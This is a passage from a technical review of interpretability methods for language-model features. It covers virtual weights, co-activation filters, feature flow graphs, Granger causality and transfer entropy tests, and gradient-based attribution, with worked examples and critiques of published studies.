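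The same thing happens in a model trained on real text. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) studied a one-layer transformer whose 2.9 million parameters expand into about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs. The largest direct weight from the input token "IN" raises the score of "utions", which never follows it in the training text. Large weights aren't always misleading, though. A feature for Chinese text had its largest weights on the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and these weights did improve the model's predictions.

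Turner and colleagues scored every weight by its estimated effect on the model's output probabilities. Removing the 70% of weights with the least effect raised the prediction loss by about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1 nats. However, 47.6% of a random sample of weights were helpful on average, so even a perfect filter would leave tens of millions of weights to interpret. These percentages may not carry over to links between features, because the model has only one layer, so its features have no later features to influence.

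#### Why filtering by co-activation hides inhibition

An obvious remedy is to ignore pairs that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues multiply each virtual weight by a co-activation statistic and call the result target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA:

$$\text{TWERA}_{st} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z_s z_t]}{\mathbb{E}[z_t]}\, V_{st}.$$

The fraction is the source's average activation, with more weight on tokens where the target is more active. The last two columns of the table show the calculation for a target that has the same activation whenever it is on. The Hebrew-text feature drops to zero and the plural-noun feature ranks first. When Ameisen and colleagues applied the measure to a feature that promotes names of games, many more of its strongest links made sense.

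The filter can score weak links too high and links that suppress a target too low. The "any noun" feature has almost no virtual weight but scores 1.0 because it is so active, and Ameisen and colleagues likewise found that many tiny virtual weights received high scores. In "She fed the dogs", the plural-noun feature adds 4 to the target's input, while the object feature, also with an activation of 4, adds −6. The total is −2, so the "plural subject" feature stays off, as it should. But since the object feature always turns the target off, the two are never active together, and their link scores zero, like the Hebrew-text link.

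This kind of inhibition can make a feature selective. Turner and colleagues describe a feature that is active on line breaks in code. Attention gives it similar amounts of input on line breaks and other whitespace, but strong negative weights from the other whitespace tokens keep it mostly off there. A researcher who filtered by co-activation could miss why the feature distinguishes the two. Attribution graphs, which map direct influences on a single prompt, can also miss this inhibition because they leave out inactive features. To find inhibitory links, researchers have to keep the large negative virtual weights and test them by switching the source off and checking whether the target comes on.

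### The addition weights

Another way to reduce interference is to study fewer features. Ameisen and colleagues ran their models on all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=", with a and b from 0 to 99, and kept only features active on at least 10 of them. In the 18-layer model this left 2,931 features. Most of the virtual weights between them were then readable, meaning that the link fitted what the two features responded to.

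The weights mainly connect three groups of features. Features in the first group detect one of the numbers being added, such as a number ending in 6. These feed "lookup table" features, which respond to combinations such as a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9. The lookup table features feed features for the sum, such as "ends in 5".

The model needs the middle group because a feature that takes its input directly from the two numbers can't respond to every sum equal to 5 and to nothing else. Before the threshold is applied, such a feature's input is the sum of one contribution from each number. Its inputs on 1+4 and 2+3 therefore add up to the same total as its inputs on 1+3 and 2+4. If the first two are positive, at least one of the others must be too, so the feature also responds to a sum of 4 or 6.

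This restriction avoids part of the problem with inhibition, because it requires each feature to be active somewhere in the set of prompts but doesn't require both to be active at once. This also means that some of the remaining pairs may never be active together on any sum. The virtual weights also leave out the attention step that brings the two numbers to the "=" token.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the scheme on one sum, 36+59, in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they reversed the sign of the "ends in 6" features, the lookup features for 6 and 9 and the features for sums ending in 5 weakened, while the features for the approximate size of the sum mostly stayed the same. The model answered 98 instead of 95. These results support the links around those features, but the other links on the map are still candidates.

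### Weights that run through attention

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, use weights to find features that affect attention patterns. They multiply each SAE feature's decoder vector by the query and key matrices of every head in the next layer. This gives feature $i$ a query vector $q_i$ and feature $j$ a key vector $k_j$ in each head, and the score for the pair is

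$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}},$$

where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of those vectors. A high score means that feature $i$ on "sees" would draw the head's attention towards a token with feature $j$.

They ran a softmax over these scores as if every feature in the dictionary were a separate token, and flagged two types of specialist. A *query specialist* gives more than 95% of its simulated attention to ten features in at least one head. A *key hub* receives on average more than 25% of the simulated attention of the ten features that attend to it most.

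To check the flags, Liu and Deng removed each flagged feature on the prompt where it was most active. For comparison, they took the same token and removed an unflagged feature whose decoder vector had a similar length. Across 35 sets of up to 100 such pairs, the median effect on attention was 43 to 2,161 times as large for query specialists as for the comparison features, and 9 to 37 times as large for key hubs.

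The experiment shows that the flagged features affect attention, but it doesn't test whether features $i$ and $j$ interact as their score predicts. Real tokens carry many features at once, and these compete for attention, which the simulation leaves out. The method also covers only the next layer, and only where a head attends, not what it copies. Testing a candidate therefore requires tracking both the attention pattern and the copied content on an actual prompt.

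Liu and Deng also use weights to link features to output tokens. In two Gemma 2 models, about a quarter of features had an output direction that favoured a coherent group of tokens, such as "freezer", "cold" and "ice". Removing such a feature changed the score of its top token more than removing a comparison feature did in 88–100% of pairs across Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. These links help in choosing targets near the output, but most features don't favour a coherent group of tokens.

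### Feature flow graphs

Some apparent links are really one feature that appears in several layers. Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, look for these by comparing decoder vectors using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. For each residual-stream feature after a layer of Gemma 2 2B, they find the most similar feature in each of the stream before the layer, the MLP output and the attention output.

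| Where the similarity is high | Likely origin |
|---|---|
| Earlier residual stream only | The feature passed through the layer |
| Earlier residual stream, and MLP or attention | The layer processed an existing feature |
| MLP or attention only | The layer created the feature |
| Nowhere | Unexplained |

Repeating this layer by layer produces a *flow graph*. One graph traces a particle-physics feature in layer 24 back to the start of the model. The feature it traces to in layer 7 had a similarity of 0.82 to an MLP feature about datasets and measurements, but only 0.30 to a feature about dark matter in the residual stream below. Laptev and colleagues interpret this as the MLP adding a theme to an existing one.

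They checked the matches on 250 samples from each of four datasets and recorded which matches of each active feature were also active. In Gemma, the largest group of features had no active match. They also compared features whose MLP match alone was active with features whose MLP and attention matches were both active. As expected, similarity to attention features differed significantly between these two groups in every test. But similarity to MLP features differed in 72% of tests, and similarity to earlier residual features in 67%, even though the groups did not differ in whether those matches were active. The similarity scores therefore separate the groups less cleanly than the method implies.

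In a second test, on 13,106 active features in layers 6, 12 and 18, Laptev and colleagues removed a feature's match and checked whether the feature switched off. Removing the closest match switched features off much more often than removing a random one of the five closest. Features with active matches in several places usually switched off only when all the matches were removed. Many features stayed on even without any active match, and Laptev and colleagues list attention between tokens and interactions with other features among the causes they may have missed.

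I think this test mostly confirms that features persist. If two features have nearly the same decoder vector, they are probably one signal that two dictionaries have each learned, so removing it at the lower layer also removes it at the higher one. A match in the MLP's output is much the same, because the residual stream adds that output in. It shows where the signal entered the stream, but not which earlier feature caused the MLP to write it. Conversely, a plural-noun feature can drive a plural-verb feature even if their decoder vectors are perpendicular.

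Before running other tests, researchers can still use flow graphs to merge repeated features and choose where to intervene. When Laptev and colleagues tried to suppress scientific topics in generated text, turning down matched features in several layers worked better than turning down only the initial features.

### Co-activation statistics

Researchers can also look for features that tend to be active on the same tokens. In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) did this for all 6 billion pairs of features in adjacent layers of GPT-2 small, using 10 million tokens of text. They measured correlation, *sufficiency* (how often the later feature was active when the earlier one was) and *necessity* (how often the earlier one was active when the later one was).

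Many of the strongest links again connected versions of the same feature in successive layers. A feature for "panic" appeared in each of the first six layers, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 between adjacent layers. But at a correlation cutoff of 0.95, more than half of the features in each layer had no counterpart in the next.

Other links resembled logic gates. When a feature for Estonia was active, two features in the previous layer, one for the Baltic region and one for names associated with Estonia, were both active at least 99.9% of the time. Balcells and colleagues label this an AND relationship. But the same numbers would appear if both earlier features responded to the word "Estonia" and either one could activate the later feature, or if neither affected it. Distinguishing these possibilities requires intervening on each feature separately.

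Many correlations are also unreliable or undefined because the features are rare. Between layers 4 and 5, 86% of pairs were active together ten times or fewer in the 10 million tokens. When Balcells and colleagues removed earlier features, the size of the effect on later features was only weakly related to their correlation. One likely reason is shared causes, the confounders in the worked example. The statistics also compare features only on the same token, so they miss influence between tokens, such as from "dogs" to "sees".

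#### Training features to predict the next layer

Dictionaries for different layers are usually trained separately, and one feature may correspond to a scattered set of features in the next layer. In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) train the dictionaries to align across layers. They first train each layer's features to predict the next layer's activations. Then they work backwards from the output, keeping only 32 active features per token and training each layer's features to predict the active features of the layer above.

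Links between these features are much more concentrated than those between standard SAE features. On GPT-2 Large, a feature's five strongest virtual weights made up 55% of its total absolute virtual weight, compared with 23% for standard SAEs and 37% for the best alternative. Kaneko and colleagues could trace a feature for positive evaluations, such as "excellent performance", from layer 14 to layer 17. They could also trace a feature for speech that split into one for content and one for attribution.

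Two control experiments show that concentrated weights alone are weak evidence. The table gives averages over eight models. The last column is the share of variance that a linear regression on the current layer's inputs could predict in the next layer's feature inputs, before the top 32 are selected.

| Method | Weight on the five strongest links | Variance predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse-to-sparse training | 54% | 59% |
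| Direct map from one set of features to the next | 77% | 31% |
| Treating the next layer's state as a copy of the current one | not defined | 32% |

The direct map has the most concentrated links but predicts no better than copying. Copying predicts a third of the variance because the residual stream changes slowly from layer to layer.

Persistence may also explain many of the remaining links. In a small test with 50 features per method, a language model judged that a feature and its strongest successor represented the same concept in 72% of cases, compared with 48% for the best alternative method tested and 2% for random pairs. Links between features for the same concept are useful for following that concept through the layers, but they are poor examples of one feature driving another.

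Kaneko and colleagues acknowledge that their measures of correspondence overlap with what they trained the features to do, so they rely on interventions for independent evidence. Those interventions measured changes in the model's output rather than in the linked feature, so they show that the features affect the output but don't test the individual links. The regression has a similar limit because it uses all the features in a layer at once. A high score for the layer doesn't establish that any one source feature improves the prediction of its target once the other features are known.

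## Testing whether one feature predicts another

Researchers can test a candidate link without changing anything in the model by checking whether the source feature's recorded activations improve predictions of the target feature. The standard tool for this predictive attribution is a test for time series that the economist Clive Granger published in 1969.

### Granger's test

Let $T$ be the target, $S$ the source, $Z$ any other variables to control for, and $k$ the time step. The researcher first predicts the target from its own past and the past of $Z$, which leaves an error $\varepsilon$:

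$$T_k = a + \sum_{i=1}^{p} b_i T_{k-i} + \sum_{i=1}^{r} c_i Z_{k-i} + \varepsilon_k .$$

The researcher then adds the source's past and fits all the coefficients again, which leaves an error $\varepsilon'$:

$$T_k = a' + \sum_{i=1}^{p} b'_i T_{k-i} + \sum_{i=1}^{r} c'_i Z_{k-i} + \sum_{i=1}^{q} g_i S_{k-i} + \varepsilon'_k .$$

The last step compares the two errors. Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2009), in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables*, give the usual measure, the logarithm of a ratio of variances:

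$$F_{S \to T \mid Z} = \ln \frac{\mathrm{var}(\varepsilon)}{\mathrm{var}(\varepsilon')} .$$

If the error variance falls from 1 to 0.8, then $F = \ln(1/0.8) = 0.22$. If the source does not improve the prediction, $F$ is zero. The lags $p$, $q$ and $r$ are how many past steps of each variable enter the prediction. This is ordinary Granger causality when $Z$ is empty and *conditional* Granger causality otherwise.

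On the data used for fitting, $F$ is never negative, because setting the new coefficients to zero in the second regression would give $F = 0$, so even a useless source will score slightly above zero by chance. With $n$ independent samples, $nF$ for a useless source roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with $q$ degrees of freedom, so the 5% cutoff for one lag is 3.84. On 10 million tokens, a source passes that cutoff if it reduces the error variance by 0.00004%. Statistical significance is therefore almost worthless for recordings of this size, and $F$ on held-out texts is much more informative.

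The word "causality" in "Granger causality" is misleading. Barnett and colleagues point out that a Granger link differs from a physical causal link, which one can identify unambiguously only by perturbing the system.

### Transfer entropy

Linear regression can miss a source that matters in a nonlinear way. Transfer entropy, which Thomas Schreiber introduced in 2000, replaces the error variance with entropy, a general measure of uncertainty. It is the drop in uncertainty about the target when the source's past joins the other variables:

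$$TE_{S \to T \mid Z} = H(T_k \mid T^-, Z^-) - H(T_k \mid T^-, Z^-, S^-) = I(T_k ; S^- \mid T^-, Z^-),$$

where the minus sign marks the past of a variable. The right-hand side is a *conditional mutual information*: how much the target and the source's past reveal about each other, given everything after the bar.

For Gaussian variables, the two measures are the same up to a factor of two. A Gaussian variable with variance $\sigma^2$ has entropy $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi e \sigma^2)$. Subtracting one such entropy from another cancels everything except the variances, so

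$$TE = \tfrac{1}{2} \ln \frac{\mathrm{var}(\varepsilon)}{\mathrm{var}(\varepsilon')} = \tfrac{1}{2} F .$$

The fall from 1 to 0.8 therefore corresponds to a transfer entropy of 0.11 nats, or 0.16 bits. *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance* (2010) extends the result to groups of variables and concludes that nonlinear versions of Granger's test add nothing when the data are Gaussian. Sparse features are zero on most tokens and so are far from Gaussian, which means the choice of test matters for them. A nonzero Granger score still implies a nonzero transfer entropy, but the transfer entropy can be nonzero even when the Granger score is zero.

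Transfer entropy is harder to estimate. Barnett and colleagues warn that dividing continuous values into bins and counting often fails to converge to the right answer. They also know of no general formula for the distribution of scores from a source that doesn't help predict the target, so researchers usually have to generate it by shuffling the data.

Both measures are averages over all the time steps. *Local Granger Causality* (2020) splits the Gaussian version into one value per step, and these values average to the ordinary score. Applied to features, this would show on which tokens the source improves the prediction. The value is negative on tokens where the source makes the prediction worse.

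### What counts as the past

Granger had a single time axis in mind, but a transformer has two candidates.

| | Time is token position | Time is layer depth |
|---|---|---|
| One sample | one token in a text | one token in a text, for a fixed pair of layers |
| Target's past | the same feature on earlier tokens | some counterpart of the target in lower layers, on the same token |
| Source's past | the source on earlier tokens | the source in its own, lower layer |
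| Candidates for $Z$ | other features on earlier tokens, the identity of the tokens, their position | other features in the source's layer, the identity of the token, its position |
| Influence left out | from the source on the same token | from other tokens |

The test needs to cover both layers and tokens. In "The dogs that the woman sees", the plural-noun feature is active four tokens before the plural-verb feature. A test along the layers at "sees" would find no active source, while a test along the tokens would find one but miss any lower-layer feature on "sees" itself. The architecture suggests defining the target's past as every node in a lower layer on the same token or an earlier one.

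When layer depth is treated as time, it is unclear what counts as the target's own past. Mechanistic Validity's *C07 — Granger Causality*, an undated methods page, proposes predicting an attention head's activation from that head's activation one layer below, with and without a second head's activation. But a head exists in only one layer, as does a feature from an ordinary dictionary. Researchers can instead project the lower layer's residual stream onto the target's encoder vector, or use the lower-layer feature whose decoder vector is most similar to the target's. The second option is riskier. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) notes that two features can jointly create a target even if neither resembles it, so a matched feature may leave out most of the target's past.

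Each layer also has its own weights, so a regression fitted to layers 2 and 3 doesn't apply to layers 3 and 4. The samples for each regression therefore have to come from many tokens rather than many layers.

#### The target's own history can mislead

In economics, a variable's past value usually helps to cause its present one. In a transformer that reads a fixed text, the target feature on one token cannot affect the same feature on the next token, because influence never stays within a layer. The two values are related because both depend on lower layers. This makes the earlier value a collider, and conditioning on it can create an association where none existed.

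Suppose the topic of a text, $C$, affects the target on two successive tokens, while the source affects it only on the first:

$$T_1 = S + C, \qquad T_2 = C + N .$$

Here $S$, $C$ and the noise $N$ are independent with variance 1. The source has no effect on $T_2$ and doesn't predict it on its own. But for a given $T_1$, a higher source value means the topic contributed less, so $T_2$ will probably be lower. Adding the source as a predictor lowers the error variance from 1.5 to 1, which gives $F = \ln 1.5 = 0.41$ and a coefficient of −1 on the source. A researcher would wrongly conclude that the source suppresses the target on the next token. If the researcher also conditions on $C$, the score is zero.

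Dropping the target's history does not always solve the problem. If the source also follows the topic, the two features will be correlated across tokens even if neither influences the other. Including the target's history would account for part of that correlation, but it may also hide real influence. *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy* (2026) derives a "correlation penalty" that lowers both Granger causality and transfer entropy. When the source's past closely resembles the target's, it adds little to the prediction, however strongly the source drives the target.

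### Choosing the conditioning set

#### Lags, tokens and other features

Economists choose enough lags to cover the delay before an effect appears. But attention can reach back any distance, and a subject may be one word before its verb or fifteen. A separate coefficient for each lag describes the link badly because no single lag fits many sentences. Researchers can instead use the source feature's highest value within a window, or align sentences by grammatical role so that the source value always comes from the subject.

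Token identity is worth including unless it alone determines the source feature's value, as it does for the plural-noun feature. Position also matters because the first token of a text often has unusual activations, and many researchers drop that token.

Among the remaining features, those in the source's layer or below can be confounders, and those between the source and the target can be mediators. Features above the target don't belong in the set, since the target may affect them.

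Conditioning on every eligible feature is impractical, because a dictionary of 16,384 features with 32 lags each would need 524,288 coefficients for one target. Conditioning on none of them risks finding false links. *Causal Network Inference by Optimal Causation Entropy* (2014) shows that transfer entropy without appropriate conditioning finds many such links in tree-shaped networks, where one node drives several others. The residual stream has a similar structure, since many later features read the same signal.

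#### Partial conditioning

As a compromise, Marinazzo, Pellicoro and Stramaglia proposed in 2012 to condition on only a small set of variables for each source. They add variables one at a time, choosing those that together carry the most information about the source's past. A variable unrelated to the source can't confound its link to the target, so leaving it out loses little. In their simulations and brain recordings, conditioning on a few well-chosen variables gave results close to conditioning on everything, and sometimes better ones when data were scarce.

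Near-duplicate features are a problem for this method. If the activations of the plural-noun feature and its near-duplicate in Pythia-70m rise and fall together, partial conditioning would select the duplicate first, and the source's score would drop to almost zero.

#### PC and PCMCI

Other methods learn the conditioning set from the data. The PC algorithm starts with a link between every pair of variables. It deletes the link between two variables if they are independent, then if they are independent given one of their neighbours, then given two, and so on. It then finds the direction of some of the remaining links by looking for colliders. In a transformer, the order of layers and tokens already determines the directions.

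PCMCI, which Jakob Runge and colleagues developed for time series such as climate records, adapts this in two stages. The first stage runs a PC-style search for each variable's *parents*, the past variables that still predict it once the other strong predictors are known. The second stage tests whether $S$ predicts $T$ given the parents of both. Conditioning on the parents of $T$ removes indirect routes and shared causes, and conditioning on the parents of $S$ removes the effect of $S$'s own history, which otherwise produces many false links between slowly changing variables.

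Both methods assume that there are no hidden common causes and that no effects cancel exactly. In a neural network, a complete set of parents would also determine the source exactly, leaving no variation for PCMCI to test. Its second stage therefore works only to the extent that the parents are incomplete or the dictionary leaves some of the activation unexplained.

### Why a score is not a flow from source to target

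A transfer entropy of 1 bit does not always mean that one bit travelled from the source to the target. James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015) show this in *Information Flows?* with two small examples built on exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

In the first example, $X$ is a fair coin flip at every step, and the next value of $Y$ is the XOR of the current $X$ and $Y$. A feature for "inside quotation marks" would behave similarly, since each quotation mark switches it on or off. The current $X$ and $Y$ together determine the next $Y$, but neither alone helps to predict it, so the information belongs to their combination. The transfer entropy from $X$ to $Y$ is nevertheless 1 bit, because the measure conditions on $Y$'s past. Conditioning on $X$ first would be equally valid and would attribute the whole bit to $Y$'s past instead.

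In the second example, $X$ and $Y$ are both coin flips and their XOR sets a third variable, $Z$. The transfer entropy from either input to $Z$ is zero, so a pairwise search would find no links. Conditioning on the other input raises each score to 1 bit. The scores then add up to 2 bits, although $Z$ contains only 1 bit.

Conditioning, as James and colleagues stress, does not subtract a variable's influence. They explain this by dividing the information that two inputs carry about a target into four parts: what only the source provides ($U_S$), what only the other input provides, what both provide redundantly ($R$), and what appears only when both are known, called synergy ($Y\!n$). Then

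$$I(S;T) = U_S + R, \qquad I(S;T \mid O) = U_S + Y\!n,$$

where $O$ is the other input. Conditioning on $O$ removes the redundant part and adds the synergy. The near-duplicate plural-noun features lose their score for the first reason, and XOR inputs gain theirs for the second.

Less extreme gates have the same problem. If a target is on only when two independent, fair inputs are both on, each input provides 0.31 bits of information about the target alone and 0.5 bits once the other input is known. *Can Transfer Entropy Infer Information Flow in Neuronal Circuits for Cognitive Processing?* (2019) examines all 16 two-input logic gates and finds that transfer entropy assigns unequal values to inputs that matter equally. James and colleagues do not object to transfer entropy as a measure of reduced uncertainty, which is all that predictive attribution requires.

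### Studies of real networks

Few published studies appear to run Granger's test from one feature to another. The closest studies test a feature's own past, compare whole blocks of activations, or search for a graph without using a time series.

#### Past features and later activations

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, come closest to Granger's design. They used SAEs with 16,384 features, trained on one layer of Pythia-160M and one of Gemma 2 2B, and measured how much of each token's activation the SAE failed to reconstruct. They then added the features from an earlier token, each multiplied by its own fitted weight, and measured how much of that error this removed. They fitted the weights on 200 documents and evaluated them on another 100.

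| Model and SAE type | Error removed by the previous token's features | Error removed by features from further back |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, BatchTopK | 0.89% | 0.22% (32 tokens) |
| Pythia, Matryoshka | 0.61% | 0.13% (32 tokens) |
| Gemma, both types | about 0.40% | about 0.02% (16 tokens) |

In a control experiment, the weights were refitted using earlier features from unrelated text, made by joining sentences from different documents. This slightly increased the error, so the improvement didn't come merely from having extra weights to fit.

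The gains are small, partly because the SAE has already used the current token, whose activation contains much of what the model gathered from earlier tokens. A reduction of 0.89% corresponds to an $F$ of about 0.009. Between 76% and 91% of the weights were positive, so a feature active on one token usually predicts more activation in the same direction on the next.

In this design, each feature can contribute only along its own direction, so the experiment tests whether features persist, not whether, for example, a plural-noun feature predicts a plural-verb feature. Testing that would take a full matrix of weights from every past feature to every current one, or about 268 million weights per lag. The control also doesn't remove shared causes, such as a document's topic, which affects both earlier and later tokens.

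#### Mutual information between blocks

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, compress the activations to avoid having too many variables. In one experiment, they trained an eight-layer transformer on web text. They trained a second network to replace each layer's states on a block of 16 successive tokens with one of 1,024 codes. Another set of 64 codes represented the last layer's state on the final token, which determines the next word. They estimated mutual information by counting how often the codes occurred together, and divided each estimate by the largest one in the experiment. The most recent block and the last layers shared the most information with the final state, though earlier blocks also shared some.

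They then tried to separate the final token from the 15 before it. They report a conditional value of about 0.3 for what the earlier tokens add once the final token is known. This is much lower than the unconditional value for the block, and they conclude that the final token accounts for most of the dependence. Their formula computes something else. It takes the information in all 16 tokens and subtracts the information in the earlier 15. Let $E$ be the earlier tokens, $L$ the final one and $D$ the state to be predicted. By the chain rule for mutual information,

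$$I(E, L ; D) - I(E ; D) = I(L ; D \mid E).$$

The value of 0.3 is therefore what the final token adds to the 15 earlier tokens. A low value suggests that the earlier tokens already carried most of the information, the opposite of the published conclusion. The value is also rough, because Ustaomeroglu and colleagues approximated the second term using the whole block and the following token.

A second experiment used no conditioning. On text from an artificial grammar, the information shared between the prompt's activations and later states fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten generated tokens. On a task of finding a path through a graph, the shared information stayed high, and on short paths it was higher for the second step than for the first. This fits with a model that works backwards from the goal. But the prompt contains the whole graph and so affects both sets of states,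 which would make them dependent even if the model computed each step only on reaching it.

#### The PC algorithm on features of image generators

In *Beyond the Black Box*, Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025) applied the PC algorithm to features of Stable Diffusion 1.4, which turns noise into an image over many steps. They trained SAEs at an early, middle and late step and ran the model on 10,000 captions. For each image, they recorded whether each feature was among the ten strongest at each step. The PC algorithm then linked features across steps. In one graph, an early feature for a cat's whole face connects to a middle feature for the centre of the face, and then to late features for the eyes and the mouth.

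Changing the whole-face feature altered the entire face, while changing the eye feature altered mainly the eyes. Switching off the strongest feature at the early step also changed images far more than doing so at the late step. These experiments support the idea that earlier features are more global. They don't test the links between features, because Kong and colleagues measured how the image changed, not whether changing one feature changed the feature linked to it.

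Several choices make the links hard to interpret as influence within the model. The caption "a cat" can activate both the face and the eye features, but the algorithm's input table contains only features, so the caption is a hidden common cause. Each list has exactly ten places, so adding one feature removes another, which makes otherwise unrelated features dependent. In the theory behind the graph, a whole face is an effect of its parts, although the model computes the whole-face feature first. The arrows describe how concepts fit together in images and need not follow the order of computation.

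#### Other uses of the terms

Some studies use these terms without running such a test. *MLP Can Be A Good Transformer Learner* (2024) reports the "transfer entropy" from attention layers to a network's output, but calculates it by switching off the source layer, which is an ablation. Bai (2025), in *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN*, describes next-token prediction as Granger inference, with tokens rather than features as the variables.

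### Where the tests go wrong

#### Shared inputs and slow features

Granger's test can mislead in a transformer mainly because every feature reads from a residual stream that many others also read, according to Mechanistic Validity. The paper suggests treating links that run in both directions as a warning sign of a shared cause.

A stricter version of this check tests links that the architecture makes impossible. On text that the model didn't write, a feature in the last layer can't influence a first-layer feature on a later token. If the plural-verb feature still predicts the plural-noun feature a few tokens later, the association must come from the text. The scores for these impossible links show roughly how much confounding might contribute to the scores for possible ones.

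Features that follow the topic are especially troublesome. In a court report, a slowly changing "law" feature will predict features for judges, appeals and Latin phrases for hundreds of tokens, whether or not it affects any of them. Luo and colleagues found that such persistence is common. In natural documents, the signal along a feature's direction was about 40% as strong after 16 tokens as after one, according to their fitted curve. This fell to about 8% when they joined sentences from different documents. They also trained a new kind of SAE that learns how long each feature lasts. Its slowest features identified the subject of a text nearly as well as features chosen using subject labels.

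Researchers can add the slow features to the conditioning set or subtract each feature's average within a document. If they test significance by shuffling, they should swap whole documents. Shuffling single tokens destroys each feature's persistence as well as the link between features, so almost any pair of slow features will look significant by comparison.

#### Almost no error left to explain

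A network's layers are deterministic, so a rich conditioning set can predict the target almost perfectly, and $F$ then becomes unstable. If the target has variance 1 and adding the source reduces the error variance from 0.002 to 0.001, $F$ is 0.69, although the source explains only 0.1% of the target's variance. $F$ is only a third as large for a reduction from 1 to 0.8. If the source removes the error completely, $F$ is infinite, as it would be in the worked example with $C$ and $M$ known, where the direct effect was only −0.2. Adding slightly more to the conditioning set, such as the whole state of an intermediate layer, makes $F$ zero instead. Researchers should therefore report the absolute reduction in error alongside the ratio.

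#### Features that are nearly always zero

Rare features are active together so seldom, as the co-activation counts for GPT-2 small showed, that a few texts can determine the result. Luo and colleagues excluded features that were active fewer than 256 times when measuring persistence. This helps reliability but leaves the rarest features untested.

Sparsity also limits the score. If a feature is recorded just as on or off and is on for one token in a thousand, its entropy is 0.011 bits, so even a perfect predictor can't score higher than that. Ranking links by raw transfer entropy therefore favours common features. Dividing by the target's remaining entropy corrects for this.

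Linear regression has a different weakness, because most of its errors come from tokens where the target is zero. One can instead model separately whether the target is active and how strongly, or predict its pre-activation in the encoder, before the threshold sets it to zero. Predicting the pre-activation also detects sources that suppress the target, even if they are never active at the same time as it.

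#### Too many pairs

Balcells and colleagues had 6 billion pairs of features from adjacent layers of GPT-2 small. If none of these pairs were linked, testing each at a 5% cutoff would still produce about 300 million false links. To keep the chance of even one false link below 5%, a researcher would need a cutoff of about $8 \times 10^{-12}$ per pair. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false links among those reported. It is simpler to use the weights to choose candidate pairs, then test only those on fresh text.

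Corrections of this kind address only associations that arise by chance. Two features that respond to the same topic are statistically dependent, so with enough text their association will pass any cutoff.

### Information that is readable but unused

Even a reliable prediction may depend on information that the rest of the network does not use. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) compared what can be read from a model with what affects its answers. The study used six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in training. On four families of tasks, Xun trained a probe, a simple classifier, to read a target variable from the residual stream. Xun then pushed the activations along the probe's direction and measured the change in the gap between the right answer's score and that of its nearest rival.

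From the earliest checkpoint, after 1,000 training steps, the probes scored at least 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, pushing along the probe's direction had no clear effect compared with random directions. In four of the other five, all early in training, it made the right answer less likely. The only clear improvement was in the largest model after 8,000 steps, and it was gone by the next checkpoint. About two of the 48 results would cross Xun's threshold by chance.

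The "lag" in Xun's title is between training checkpoints and doesn't concern the order of layers or tokens. The variable became readable at an earlier checkpoint than any at which it reliably affected the answer. The experiment can't rule out small effects in the larger models, where random directions typically moved the score by more than the largest average effect that Xun measured anywhere. A probe also finds the direction that is best for reading the variable, which may differ from the one that later layers use.

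SAE features can be inert in the same way. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, looked for features matching 83 concepts in a published SAE for GPT-2 small. Of the features that passed the usual correlational test, 14% had no causal effect. A few features were also the closest match for dozens of unrelated concepts, so a link to one of them could be given many different labels.

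## Computing direct influence with attribution graphs

A prediction test can show that the plural-noun feature carries information about the plural-verb feature, but not that the model uses this information. On a single prompt, researchers have every weight and activation, so they can directly calculate how much of the target's value came from each source. The simplest method uses a gradient.

### Gradient times activation

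Let $T(z)$ be the target's value when the source has activation $z$ and the prompt stays the same. The gradient is the slope of this function at the source's actual activation, $z_s$. If the function were a straight line, switching the source off would change the target by exactly the slope times the activation. In general this is only a first-order estimate:

$$T(z_s) - T(0) \approx z_s \left.\frac{\partial T}{\partial z}\right|_{z = z_s}.$$

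An ordinary gradient estimates a total effect, because it lets mediators, attention patterns and normalisation all respond. It also takes less compute than ablation, which needs a separate run for each earlier feature. A single backward pass applies the chain rule from the target down towards the input and gives the slope for every earlier feature at once.

The estimate fails when the function bends between zero and $z_s$. Suppose the source has activation 4 and $T = \max(0, 2z - 6)$. The target is 2 and the slope is 2, so the estimate is $4 \times 2 = 8$, but switching the source off lowers the target by only 2. If instead $T = \min(z, 1)$, the slope at 4 is zero, so the estimate is zero, but switching the source off lowers the target by 1. Attention often behaves like the second case. A head that already gives nearly all its attention to "dogs" barely responds to a small change in the score.

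Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, repair this by averaging the slope over the whole way from a reference value $z^*$ to the actual value:

$$IG_s = (z_s - z_s^*) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial T}{\partial z_s}\Big(z^* + \alpha\,(z - z^*)\Big)\, d\alpha .$$

In the first case the slope is 0 for three quarters of the way and 2 for the last quarter. The average is 0.5, and 0.5 × 4 gives the correct answer of 2. In the second case the average slope is 0.25, which gives 1, also correct.

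For a single source, integrated gradients are a slow way to compute an ablation. They are useful when $z$ contains many features that change together, because the features' attributions add up to the total change in the target. But because the other features change too, a feature's attribution is not the effect of removing that feature alone. With both inputs on, integrated gradients give each input of an AND or OR gate 0.5, the same as its Shapley value. Gradient times activation gives each AND input 1 and each OR input 0, which are the effects of removing one input.

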